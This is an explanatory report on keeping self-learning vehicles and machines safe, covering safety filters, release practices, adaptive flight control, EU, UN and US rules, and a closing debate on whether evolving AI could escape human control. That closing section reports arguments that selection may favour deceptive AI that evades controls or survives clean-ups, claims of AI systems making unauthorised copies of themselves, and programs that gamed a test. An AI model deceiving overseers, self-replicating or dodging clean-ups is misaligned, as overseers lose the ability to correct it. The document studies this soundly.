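A control barrier function can correct a command without handing over to another controller. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of danger. Every command must then satisfy:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The constant α sets how quickly the machine may approach the edge. As h shrinks, so does the permitted speed of approach, and at the edge it is zero. Suppose a scooter must stay at least one metre from a pedestrian who is standing still. If h is the distance minus one metre, the rule becomes:

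speed ≤ α × (distance − 1 metre)

With α at 1 per second, the scooter may approach at 2 m/s from 3 metres away but at only 0.5 m/s from 1.5 metres. If the policy commands a higher speed, a filter reduces it to the highest permitted one. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) describes how to combine a control goal with such a safety condition in one calculation, so that the machine pursues the goal only as far as the condition allows.

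The filter interferes less than a complete takeover, but engineers have to set its parameters to suit the real machine. At 2 m/s, the filter in the example requires braking at 2 m/s². If wet leaves allow only 1 m/s², the scooter cannot brake hard enough to comply. Lowering α to 0.5 would solve this, but the scooter would have to start slowing down five metres away instead of three. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) extends the theory to machines with limited motors and brakes and covers its use in automotive safety systems.

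The permitted speed also depends on how other people move. With α at 1 and the pedestrian three metres away, it falls from 2 m/s to 0.6 m/s if the pedestrian walks towards the scooter at 1.4 m/s. Xu's team also studied what happens when a machine moves differently from its model. But no choice of α helps if the detector misses the pedestrian, because the filter then has no distance to use.

### Limits on how the software may change

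An operator can also restrict the learning itself, for example with regression tests, in which engineers rerun tests that the old version passed. This catches the loss of known skills, as in the planners that Li, Mao and colleagues retrained. It misses faults that no test covers, and repeatedly selecting policies by their test results can favour those that behave well only in the test.

*An Industrial Experience Report about Challenges from Continuous Monitoring, Improvement, and Deployment* (2022), by Nouri, Berger and Törner, two of whom worked at Volvo Cars, draws on interviews with eight industry specialists about automated driving. As well as testing each change, a team must first work out which other parts it affects and which safety work to repeat. Even a slight change to a function's speed range may require a new hazard analysis, which takes weeks or months. Companies may therefore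 group several changes into one analysis, which delays what they could learn from each.

In silent testing, often called shadow mode, the new version runs on the vehicle beside the old one. It receives the same sensor data and calculates what it would do, but only the old version controls the vehicle. Engineers study the cases where the two disagree. The method finds faults on real streets without putting anyone at risk, but it needs extra computing power and people to judge which version was right. If two versions of the invented scooters' policy disagreed on 1 parking trip in 200, and the fleet made 5,000 trips a day, staff would have 25 cases a day to review. They would see no disagreement if both versions missed the same pedestrian. They also would not see how people react to the new version, since it never controls a scooter.

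A staged release installs a new version on a few vehicles before the rest of the fleet, so fewer people are exposed to it at first. Internet companies such as Google and Spotify already try new features on a small group of users first. If the scooter company installed a new version on 100 scooters, they would make about 500 trips on the first day. A fault that occurs on 1 trip in 100 would almost certainly appear that day, but one that occurs on 1 trip in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of appearing. A small release also cannot reveal problems that arise only when the whole fleet behaves the same way, such as crowding at doorways. Staging also slows the release, so some vehicles wait longer for a useful fix.

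Rollback means reinstalling an earlier version of the software. It can shorten the time a fault lasts, but somebody has to notice the fault first. The company has to store old versions and check that they still work with current maps and hardware. In a fleet that learns online, rollback also erases anything useful learned since the last saved copy. It cannot undo changes outside the fleet, so commuters who gave up the bus will not necessarily return to it.

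Bounds on parameter change are simple when a parameter has a clear meaning. For example, the company could keep the scooters' passing speed within 0.5 km/h of its tested value. If the rule instead allowed a change of 0.1 km/h from the previous night's value, the speed could rise by 3 km/h in a month. In a neural network, a bound on each parameter constrains behaviour much less, because thousands of small changes can add up. A tight bound may also prevent the adaptation that the company wanted.

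Finally, engineers can freeze safety functions, such as emergency braking, while other parts learn. This keeps earlier tests of those functions relevant, but a frozen detector may become less accurate as streets and weather change. Freezing one component is not enough if its inputs can change, as Waymo's school bus fault showed.

### An F-15 that learned in flight

NASA tested many of these limits together on a heavily modified F-15 fighter in its Intelligent Flight Control System project, which aimed to help pilots control a damaged aircraft. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, reports flights in 2006 during which three small neural networks learned in real time.

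The networks supplemented an ordinary control system. It compared the aircraft's movement with the movement that the pilot's commands should have produced, and the networks added corrections for roll, pitch and yaw. Each correction depended on adjustable weights. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, give the learning rule, which for a single weight is roughly:

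rate of change of W = −G × (Z × B + L × |Z| × W)

W is the weight, Z measures the error, B is the network's input and G sets the speed of learning. The term with L pulls the weight back towards zero, which helps stop it growing without limit. The team also capped the weights and made the networks ignore small errors so they would not adapt constantly.

Limits on what the networks could do protected the aircraft if the learning went wrong anyway. The networks ran on a single computer with no backup, and the engineers worried most about a sudden, extreme command. Their original monitor returned the aircraft to its conventional controls when a measurement such as acceleration passed a limit. In a simulated fault, it switched at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g.

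The team then built a "floating limiter", which placed a moving window around each network's command. Inside the window, the command could change at any speed. The window moved slowly, so a large correction was possible only if it built up gradually. When a command reached the edge, the limiter held it there and stopped the network from learning. If the command stayed there for a fraction of a second, the conventional controls took over. In the same simulated fault, acceleration peaked at about 2.3 g.

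Two pilots flew with simulated failures. In some flights the control system made the aircraft less stable, and in others it froze the left half of the movable tail. The pilots followed another aircraft in formation and tracked a turning target. They rated handling from 1 (best) to 10 and, separately, any tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections keep the aircraft swinging.

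The results were mixed. In formation flight with reduced stability, adaptation improved one pilot's oscillation rating from 4 to 1, the same as for the undamaged aircraft. With the tail frozen two degrees from its normal position, adaptation worsened the other pilot's score for precise up-and-down aiming from 2.5 to 6. Overall, the networks somewhat reduced unwanted sideways movement when the tail was frozen, but made the aircraft more prone to oscillation in pitch. They did not make handling worse when nothing had failed.

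Several findings would matter for road vehicles too. During one formation flight, handling improved only after about 30 seconds of adaptation, which is a long time for a vehicle near a pedestrian. The ordinary controls alone coped reasonably well with the failures, so the networks' contribution was hard to measure. The pilots also adapted to the frozen tail better than the team had expected. The limiter caused no unnecessary shutdowns in normal flying but switched the networks off a few times during aggressive manoeuvres. Bomben's team also had to tune the system extensively, which they say contradicts the promise that it can cope with unforeseen failures.

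NASA continued the work with improved designs for the same F-15, which Burken, Hanson and colleagues describe in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*. *Full Scale Advanced Systems Testbed (FAST)* (Miller, 2014) reports that an F/A-18 was used to test resilient aircraft control and adaptive control of launch vehicles. A study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, examined what evidence adaptive software would need before commercial use. All the flights described here were research flights, with trained pilots who could switch the learning off.

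### Calling in an expert before trouble starts

A newer method adds a warning score to a driving policy, so that an expert can take over before a dangerous situation develops. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, call it SAGE. The expert may be a person, a program with fixed rules or another trained policy. The method works as follows:

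1. A group of learned models predicts what will happen next, including the chance of a collision or another safety violation.
2. A program combines that chance with the models' uncertainty into a risk score, which the team calls "fear".
3. It also measures how far recent predictions were from what happened. The larger this error, which the team calls "curiosity", the lower the risk score needed for a takeover.
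4. If the risk score exceeds the threshold, the expert drives for a short time.
5. The policy trains on the expert's actions, with more weight on those that seem much better than its own.

The central formulas are:

risk = β × predicted chance of a violation + (1 − β) × uncertainty

threshold = highest − surprise × (highest − lowest)

Surprise is the recent prediction error on a scale from 0 to 1. If β is 0.6, the predicted chance is 0.3 and the uncertainty is 0.5, the risk is 0.38. Suppose the threshold can range from 0.3 to 0.7. A surprise of 0.25 sets the threshold at 0.60, which is above the risk, so the policy keeps driving. A surprise of 0.9 lowers it to 0.34, which is below the risk, so the expert takes over.

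Hu's team tested the method on 500 traffic recordings from Waymo, using 400 for training and 100 for the final test. They also made harder versions, in which other vehicles behaved more dangerously, for example by cutting in. The collision rates on the test recordings were:

| Method | Ordinary traffic | More dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning (SAC) | 21.2% | 43.8% |
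| An earlier risk-aware method (FNI-RL) | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% |

In another simulation, the team moved the policy to a new route after 1,000 practice drives. Takeovers became more frequent, then declined as the policy learned. SAGE lost less performance than the other methods and recovered faster. However, the expert in this test was a policy already trained on the new route, and an operator entering an unfamiliar city might not have one.

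The team also tested a small wheeled robot indoors. It reached its goal in all 20 trials of each of four tasks, while a conventional planner succeeded in 20, 20, 8 and 10. Over nine rounds of driving and retraining on one task, the robot learned to pass behind a moving obstacle where the expert would have stopped. Success in all 80 trials is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4%, and the robot averaged less than half a metre per second.

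These are large improvements over the other learning methods, but a car that collided in 8.8% of ordinary traffic situations would be far from ready for public roads. Hu's team says the risk score may be wrong when sensors fail or a situation is highly unusual, and does not claim the method guarantees safety.

### How reliably can a vehicle recognise the unfamiliar?

SAGE needs a warning before it can call for help. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to provide one by recognising inputs that differ from a model's training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to explain why this is difficult. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain of a car made for Europe. A rare European sign is inside that domain, but the training data may include too few images of it. The model may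 also fail to learn a sign even when it has enough images. Checking whether the car is in Europe would catch only the first of these problems.

The reliability of these detectors depends on what is unfamiliar and on how many false alarms the operator accepts, so no single figure describes it. The evidence covered here is encouraging but narrow. The monitors for ship-deck cameras and the one that Stocco and Tonella retrained gave useful warnings, but only in simulation. In SAGE's route test, the average risk score rose as soon as the route changed. Hu's team reports collision rates, but not the share of dangerous situations that the score missed.

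A model's own confidence is a poor basis for deciding what a vehicle may do. Nesti's team points out that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a network give a wrong answer with very high confidence. A model that has collapsed during adaptation can also be extremely confident.

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when unfamiliar situations are rare. Suppose 5 of the scooters' 5,000 daily parking trips involve something unfamiliar. A detector that flags 95% of unfamiliar trips and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones would produce about 255 alarms a day, of which about 5 would be correct. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take one employee about eight and a half hours. That may be manageable, but the detector would still miss about one unfamiliar trip every four days.

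If the detector trains on each day's recordings, it will soon stop treating snow as unfamiliar, whether or not the policy has learned to brake on it. An operator would need to compare new trips with a fixed record of the conditions in which the vehicle was tested.

### What the limits would do for the scooters

In the invented fleet, copying high-scoring policies could spread a habit of passing pedestrians at 8 km/h. A fixed cap of 5 km/h in the motor controller would stop this whenever a scooter drives itself. The cap needs no pedestrian detector, so it works even when the scooter fails to recognise someone with an umbrella. It does not prevent slow collisions, and it lengthens a 300-metre trip to a parking place from 2.25 minutes to 3.6. If faster scooters earn more, selection will push the whole fleet up to the cap. The company should therefore choose a speed that would be acceptable if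 every scooter used it all the time.

A speed cap does not limit where scooters park. Suppose the pavement outside a station has room for 12 scooters, and each scooter follows every parking rule by standing upright, near the kerb and clear of the doors. If 60 scooters park there, people with wheelchairs or prams may be unable to get past. A monitor on each scooter would detect no fault, because no single scooter blocks the pavement.

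The company needs a limit on the street as a whole:

scooters parked there + scooters on their way there ≤ 12

Before setting off, each scooter would have to reserve a parking space through a central server. If the limit at a location were twelve scooters, the server would send the thirteenth elsewhere. It should count scooters already on their way, because otherwise five could all head for the last free space. The learning program must not be able to change the limit. A penalty in the nightly score would be weaker than a fixed limit, since the earnings from a profitable location might outweigh it. The company could also stop scooters parking in back alleys by setting the limit there to zero.

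This measure needs a working connection, so a scooter that loses contact must have somewhere safe to wait. The server has no record of a rival company's scooters, parked bicycles or a scooter that has fallen across the pavement unless staff or cameras report them. If the limit covers only the station entrance, selection will favour variants that park just outside that area, so the company would also have to set limits for the surrounding streets and keep checking how much room people have to walk.

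## What do laws and standards require of machines that change after sale?

From 20 January 2027, EU law will require makers to design machinery so that its own learning cannot change its settings in ways that could endanger people. Cars come under separate rules, which deal mainly with updates that the maker prepares and releases. In December 2026, much of this law is very new or does not yet apply:

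| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, requirements for high-risk AI in products | Apply from 2 August 2028, but not directly to cars or machinery |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| UN Regulation 156 on software updates | In force since January 2021 |
| UN Regulation 185 on automated driving systems | Not in force; countries can object until 30 January 2027 |
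| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Law since 2024; the government has planned full implementation for late 2027 |

### Machines with "self-evolving behaviour"

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, allows a machine to learn after sale but limits what the learning may change:

- The maker's risk assessment has to include hazards that it can foresee from the way the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve.
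- The maker sets the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning.
- The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.
- Safety software must record data about its decisions, which the regulation requires to be kept for one year. A log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale must cover five years.

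The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* also requires an outside assessment before sale when a component with self-evolving behaviour uses machine learning to ensure a safety function. A safety function reduces a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. A learned detector that stops a machine when somebody steps in front of it would perform such a function.

The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. Intertek (2025), a certification company, explains that the term might mean only systems that keep learning after sale, or might also include models frozen after training. Most learned models in use are frozen, so the wider reading would require outside assessment for many more products. The text supports both readings, because the rules on risk assessment refer to behaviour that evolves over the machine's life, but the list of products that need outside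 assessment does not specify when the learning has to happen.

Under either reading, the rules concern hazards, which the regulation defines as potential sources of injury or damage to health. A scooter that learns to park in a back alley may annoy residents without creating a hazard. The case for a hazard is much stronger if it learns to park where people have to step into the road to get past.

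The regulation covers ordinary standing scooters as machinery, but it may not cover scooters with a seat. It excludes two-wheeled vehicles that fall under the EU's approval rules for mopeds and motorcycles. Those rules do not cover vehicles without a seat, but a scooter with a seat may need approval as a moped.

The regulation also requires makers to assess interactions between machines that people arrange and control so that they work as a whole. This requirement might apply to a fleet whose server assigns every parking place. But it suits a production line better than it suits 1,000 scooters that only share software, so it may do little to prevent scooters from crowding outside a station.

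### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has two provisions for systems that continue to learn. Article 15 deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Developers of high-risk systems must eliminate or reduce the risk of such loops as far as possible and take measures against any that remain. This description fits a detector that trains on its own faulty labels well, but it fits the scooter company's station forecast less clearly because the forecast learned from real hires.

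Article 43 requires a new assessment when somebody substantially modifies a high-risk system. A change made by continued learning does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and documented it for the original assessment. The provider can therefore get a range of future changes approved at the start.

Neither article applies directly to cars or, since July 2026, to machinery. The AI Act lists vehicle law in a section of its annex, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to that section. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the Machinery Regulation into the same section to avoid overlapping rules. Both articles apply directly to some other systems, such as AI used as a safety component in road traffic management, for which the high-risk requirements begin on 2 December 2027.

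Machinery should still become subject to similar duties. The Omnibus requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15 and the Act's provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, but they need not reflect Article 43. The Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the maker foresaw or planned. The corresponding requirements are expected under the Omnibus to enter vehicle law "in due course", but it gives no date.

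The Omnibus also clarifies which AI systems count as safety components. A system does not serve a safety function if its only purpose is something like convenience or service efficiency. Such a system can still be a safety component if its failure or malfunction endangers people. The invented scooters' setting for how far from a doorway to park might count as service efficiency, but their setting for how fast to pass pedestrians would be harder to describe that way, even if the company adjusts it only to increase income.

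### Updates to cars

UN Regulation 156 requires a carmaker to run a software update management system, which an approval authority audits. The maker must check whether each update affects an approved function and, if so, go back to the authority. The maker must also keep records of software versions, and a car must be able to recover or reach a safe state if an update fails. Learned software follows the same process as any other software, as Abate (2021) explains in slides.

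During the 2022 discussion of the FIA paper on AI, the expert from the carmakers' association OICA agreed that a new version of AI software needs approval if it is relevant to a vehicle's type approval, the certificate that covers every vehicle of the same design.

Regulation 156 fits online learning badly. It defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including changes to its parameters. A car that changes its own parameters receives no package, so nothing prompts the maker to assess the change. Such learning may still be unlawful, because if the car's behaviour moved away from what the authority had approved, the maker could have trouble showing that the car still matched its type approval.

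The newest UN rules cover cars that drive themselves. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted them on 24 June 2026. Regulation 185 is still a draft, however. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object, it will be adopted and enter into force on the same day. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, belongs to a separate agreement whose members include the United States.

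Regulation 185 requires a safety case and a safety management system. Makers must also install equipment that records safety data and, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains, report serious occurrences after release. These records and reports should help regulators notice a fault that appears after an update. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft technical regulation did not set quantitative performance requirements or prescribe a technology, so a lot depends on how authorities judge each safety case.

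Rules for learning in service are unfinished. Documents on GlobalAutoRegs show that the working group left "software parameter adaptation", "system updates and thresholds" and driving systems built as a single AI model for a second phase. It is unclear from the list whether parameter adaptation means online learning, but the phrase describes it well. The second-phase group planned its first meeting for 7 to 11 December 2026 in The Hague and has until January 2029 to deliver draft proposals.

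GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, a proposal for a working group on learned software, warns that authorities also lack a frame of reference for auditing how companies develop it. In October 2026 the Netherlands suggested that authorities assess a company's AI management system, which would cover its data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, authorities would then not need to renew approval for each model update.

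That would suit frequent releases, because the authority would not have to examine every new set of parameters. It would also make safety depend more on the company's own process, and Waymo's detailed process did not catch its school bus fault. RDW's advance checks on Tesla's significant updates are stricter.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles. A 2026 EU amendment added technical specifications for automated parking, which approval authorities or their technical services must assess. These rules do not cover the invented scooters, because a standing scooter is not a motor vehicle under EU approval law.

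### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, a maker does not need approval for an update. Its main duty is to report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has one, and to fix it free of charge. A fix sent over the air still counts as a recall, as it did in the Waymo and Tesla cases.

The recall duty does not depend on how a defect arose, so it could apply to dangerous behaviour that a car learned after sale. But a recall report has to identify the affected vehicles and describe the defect. If every car in a fleet had developed its own policy, the maker might not know which cars to list.

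NHTSA has begun to update its voluntary guidance on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agency opened a public consultation on 31 July 2026 that will run for at least a year, and the updated guidance may include chapters on safety monitoring and improvement after deployment. Because the guidance is voluntary, it would not require a company to seek approval before its cars started learning.

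The UK's Automated Vehicles Act requires self-driving vehicles to be authorised, which makes a named company responsible for how each one drives. The law's safety benchmark is a careful and competent human driver. Shoosmiths' *UN Automated Driving Regulation* predicts that international standards will shape the technical requirements, while the Act provides authorisation, oversight and enforcement. Regulators will be able to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. These powers would still be useful if a vehicle changed in service, because the company stays responsible and the regulator can act after the first approval. The detailed rules will set out which changes a company has to report.

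### What industry standards cover

Three standards deal with changes after release in more technical detail, though companies can ignore them unless a law or contract requires their use.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in mass-produced road vehicles, excluding mopeds. It extends safety work to vehicles already in use, since information from the road may show that a model needs reassessment. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design, testing and in-service monitoring of automated driving systems. Both documents suit systems that are retrained offline.

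UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is more open because it requires a safety case but does not prescribe a technology. A company must keep the case up to date and argue that changes in learned behaviour after deployment do not compromise safety. The standard therefore allows online learning if the company can make that argument. None of the three standards provides a method for proving that a policy is safe before the machine has learned it.

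### Approving a change in advance

Aviation regulators have mostly avoided this difficulty by starting with frozen models. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) covers only models that learn offline and are frozen when the European agency approves them. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) similarly distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in operation. An aircraft maker can still retrain a frozen model, but each new version needs its own assurance.

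The US medical-device regulator, the FDA, offers another route. Since a change in the law in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan has three parts:

1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and installing them, with the results that each new version has to achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

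If the FDA authorises a manufacturer's plan for changing a medical device after sale, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. The agency's 2024 guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as ones that people install. It also distinguishes changes made to every device from adaptations that differ between hospitals or patients. This is similar to the difference between updating a whole fleet and letting each vehicle learn.

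For the invented scooters, a plan like this might allow the parking distance to vary between 5 and 20 metres from the nearest busy doorway. Each new distance would have to pass the same simulated trips, and the scooter would keep the old distance if the new one failed. The plan would not allow changes to passing speed. An assessor could judge this plan because the company has described each permitted change, but could not test a plan that allowed whatever parking rule earns the most.

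The same approach is much harder with a neural network, because the plan would have to limit the machine's behaviour instead of its parameters. It might set a minimum distance from pedestrians, and would need tests that could detect a breach. The approach also suits medical devices better because doctors can often check a result before acting on it, while pedestrians have no chance to review a scooter's decision.

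### Liability for what a machine learns

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, entitles people to compensation when a defective product injures them, damages their private property or destroys their data. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and software counts as a product.

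Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider how the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features affects its safety. The directive's introduction adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The introduction guides courts in interpreting the directive but does not create separate duties.

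Manufacturers could previously avoid liability by showing that a defect had probably not existed when the product went on sale. This defence could have covered many behaviours that a machine learned later. The directive removes it when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control.

Manufacturers can still argue that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. For a learning machine, the success of this defence may depend on how broadly a court describes the defect. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that a scooter would learn to stop at one particular ramp, but a company would struggle to claim that the general danger was unknown, because experiments had already shown that selecting for a score can produce unwanted habits.

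An injured person also has to show that the defect caused the harm, which could be difficult if the machine has changed since the accident. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. Manufacturers therefore have another reason to save the parameters a machine was using at the time of an accident.

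People cannot claim compensation under the directive merely because scooters clutter their street. Local parking rules and the terms of the company's hire licence still govern such clutter.

### One scooter and one car under the EU rules

Suppose the invented hire company builds its own standing scooters and first uses them in March 2027. It counts as their manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation, even though it does not sell them. Before then, it must consider how the parking rule could evolve and set limits that the nightly copying cannot change. It chooses the range of 5 to 20 metres described above and a top passing speed of 5 km/h.

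The company then has to decide whether the learned policy ensures a safety function. If the policy also decides when to brake for pedestrians, the scooter needs an outside assessment. If a fixed component handles braking and speed, the company has a reasonable argument that the parking rule does not need one. Keeping the parking rule separate from the safety software also reduces record-keeping. If every scooter received new safety software each night, the fleet would produce 365,000 uploads a year, and the five-year log would eventually cover about 1.8 million.

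One night, the server copies a high-scoring policy and a scooter's parking distance falls from 10 metres to 7. The company planned for this change, so it is not a substantial modification and needs no approval. Another variant later learns to stop at the foot of a wheelchair ramp, 8 metres from a doorway, so people have to go into traffic to get round it. Parking there is hazardous even though the distance is within the limits, and the company may have failed in its duty to prevent such changes.

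Even this might not be a substantial modification. An unplanned change that increases a risk meets the definition only if it also creates a need for protective devices that alter the existing safety control system, or for measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Moving a parked scooter away from a ramp may need neither. If a passer-by is injured, however, the company could be liable for the behaviour its scooter learned, and showing that no engineer chose that behaviour would not be a sufficient defence.

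Suppose the maker of a driverless car retrains its pedestrian detector to recognise people with umbrellas. An authority approved the car's driving system before sale. Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act's articles on continued learning apply. Under Regulation 156, the maker must work out whether the new detector affects an approved function. It very probably does, so the maker sends its test results to the authority, which can extend the approval or ask for more evidence.

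Once the authority agrees, the maker installs the same version on every car and records each installation. If the new detector misses cyclists and a car hits one, the maker cannot avoid liability by arguing that the original detector was safe, because the maker supplied the update. The authority could at least examine the detector before any car used it. An assessor of the scooters could have examined only the limits, because the variant that blocked the ramp did not exist yet.

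## Could an evolving fleet escape human control?

EU law will require that people can correct a learning machine at all times. Some researchers doubt that people could keep such control over software that evolves. They mostly warn about AI in general, with language models as their main examples. The invented scooters are a useful test of this argument because they have what evolution requires but depend on their company for copying, charging and repairs.

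### How evolution could weaken control

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published a detailed version of the warning, *Evolvable AI*, in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Steels is an AI researcher and the other two are evolutionary biologists. The paper defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. In its breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control copying. In its ecosystem scenario, selection arises from the environment and nobody controls copying.

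Tierra, a program that Tom Ray wrote more than 30 years ago, shows what an ecosystem scenario can produce. Its small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, and nobody scored them. Parasites evolved that skipped resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from neighbouring programs, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. The hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. This all happened in a sealed test environment, so it is evidence of how uncontrolled selection behaves, but not of how software would escape human control.

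Müller and colleagues argue that imperfect containment can make the problem worse. An antibiotic kills most bacteria, but the resistant ones survive and produce the next generation. Something similar could happen with self-copying software. Suppose a clean-up deletes 90% of ordinary copies but only 50% of copies that are harder to find, and each survivor then becomes three before the next clean-up. A hundred ordinary copies shrink to 10 and grow back to 30, while a hundred hard-to-find ones shrink to 50 and grow to 150. A variant outlasts repeated clean-ups if

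share that survives a clean-up × copies per survivor before the next one > 1

The result is 0.3 for the ordinary copies and 1.5 for the others. Both kinds would disappear if the survivors could not multiply, so the comparison with antibiotics applies only to software that gets copied between clean-ups.

The researchers want people to have complete control of AI reproduction, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The formula suggests that partial control can also work, as long as its result stays below 1 for every variant. That is hard to guarantee for variants that do not exist yet.

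According to the release, the danger might come before AI reaches human-level ability, since even the rabies virus, which has no intelligence, manipulates mammals. An efficient self-copying system would also sooner or later divert resources that people need. *Robot Evolution*, an article on the ethics of evolving physical machines, adds that robots with the intelligence of an animal could do serious harm because of their bodies, especially if many of them cooperated. A scooter could also injure somebody without being intelligent, but that wouldn't mean it could escape human control.

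Selection for intelligence could help an evolving fleet escape human control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help it deceive people or avoid their controls, whereas breeding cows for more milk does not help them escape the farmer. AI could also evolve faster than animals because it can pass on what it has learned during use and does not have to wait for a lucky mutation.

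According to The Brighter Side of News' summary, the April paper tempers some of its warnings by noting that no known AI agent can fully replicate itself and that people still provide the maintenance. It also describes catastrophe as less likely under the breeder scenario.

### The comparison with domestication

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made an earlier evolutionary argument in 2023. He expected companies and governments to adopt the most effective AI available to beat their rivals. He argued that the most effective systems would tend to be deceptive, seek power and have weak moral constraints, so competition would spread those traits even if no developer wanted them.

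Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet the minimum conditions for natural selection. But dog breeding meets the same conditions, and it has made many breeds obedient and gentle because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. The two philosophers therefore think the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People control it in a domesticated population, which "goes feral" if it regains that control. They consider house cats only partly domesticated, since most cats choose their own mates.

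Domesticated AI, whose copying people control, is not necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI for its ability to kill. The scooters' habit of parking in back alleys would also arise in a domesticated fleet, since the company controlled every copy and wrote the score that favoured the habit.

Boudry and Friederich doubt that competition necessarily makes a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want safe flights and regulators set standards. The comparison is less reassuring for scooter fleets, because the pedestrians who have to walk round the scooters aren't the ones paying for them and can't put pressure on the company by taking their money elsewhere. Pressure to protect pedestrians would have to come mainly from regulation and liability.

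The two also consider whether AI might hide selfish aims to pass human selection. They object that a system would already have to be selfish to do this, which leaves its selfishness unexplained. They have seen no compelling reason to expect deception to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it.

Two earlier examples weaken this reply, but only for small harms. The programs Ofria studied evolved to pass his test by not copying themselves during it, and they had no aims to hide. In the scooter example, the alley habit barely changed the fleet's average score at first, so an engineer could easily miss it. Neither example involves anything like a drive for dominance.

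### How close is uncontrolled evolution?

Boudry replied to the April paper in a PNAS letter of July 2026. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but called the paper's assessment of how close that danger is "overstated". His essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* gives the full argument.

Researchers disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that uses a language model to rewrite coding agents, tests the new versions and builds on the successful ones. Müller and colleagues think such methods bring AI closer to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry answers that people chose the coding tests, which largely determine which agents produce offspring. By the same reasoning, copying the fleet policies that earn the most hire income would be breeding, because people would have chosen income as the test.

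The two sides also disagree about AI models that anyone can download, copy and modify. The April paper compares their spread to an ecology, because nobody controls all the copying. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and animals to suit their own needs. With many breeders, selection may still follow human wishes, but no single breeder can recall every copy. If a hundred hire companies copied scooter policies from one another, each could switch off only its own scooters, so a bad policy might survive at the other ninety-nine.

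Boudry also rejects the idea that more cognitive ability brings a wish to escape. Chess programs have improved for decades and now play far better than any human, but they are no harder to control. The comparison suits narrow AI well, since a scooter would not acquire new aims by getting better at parking.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, defend their warning on three main grounds:

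- Testers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and a limited number of tests can miss rare catastrophic failures.
- Deception could give AI leverage over people, which it might use to gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate.
- AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers.

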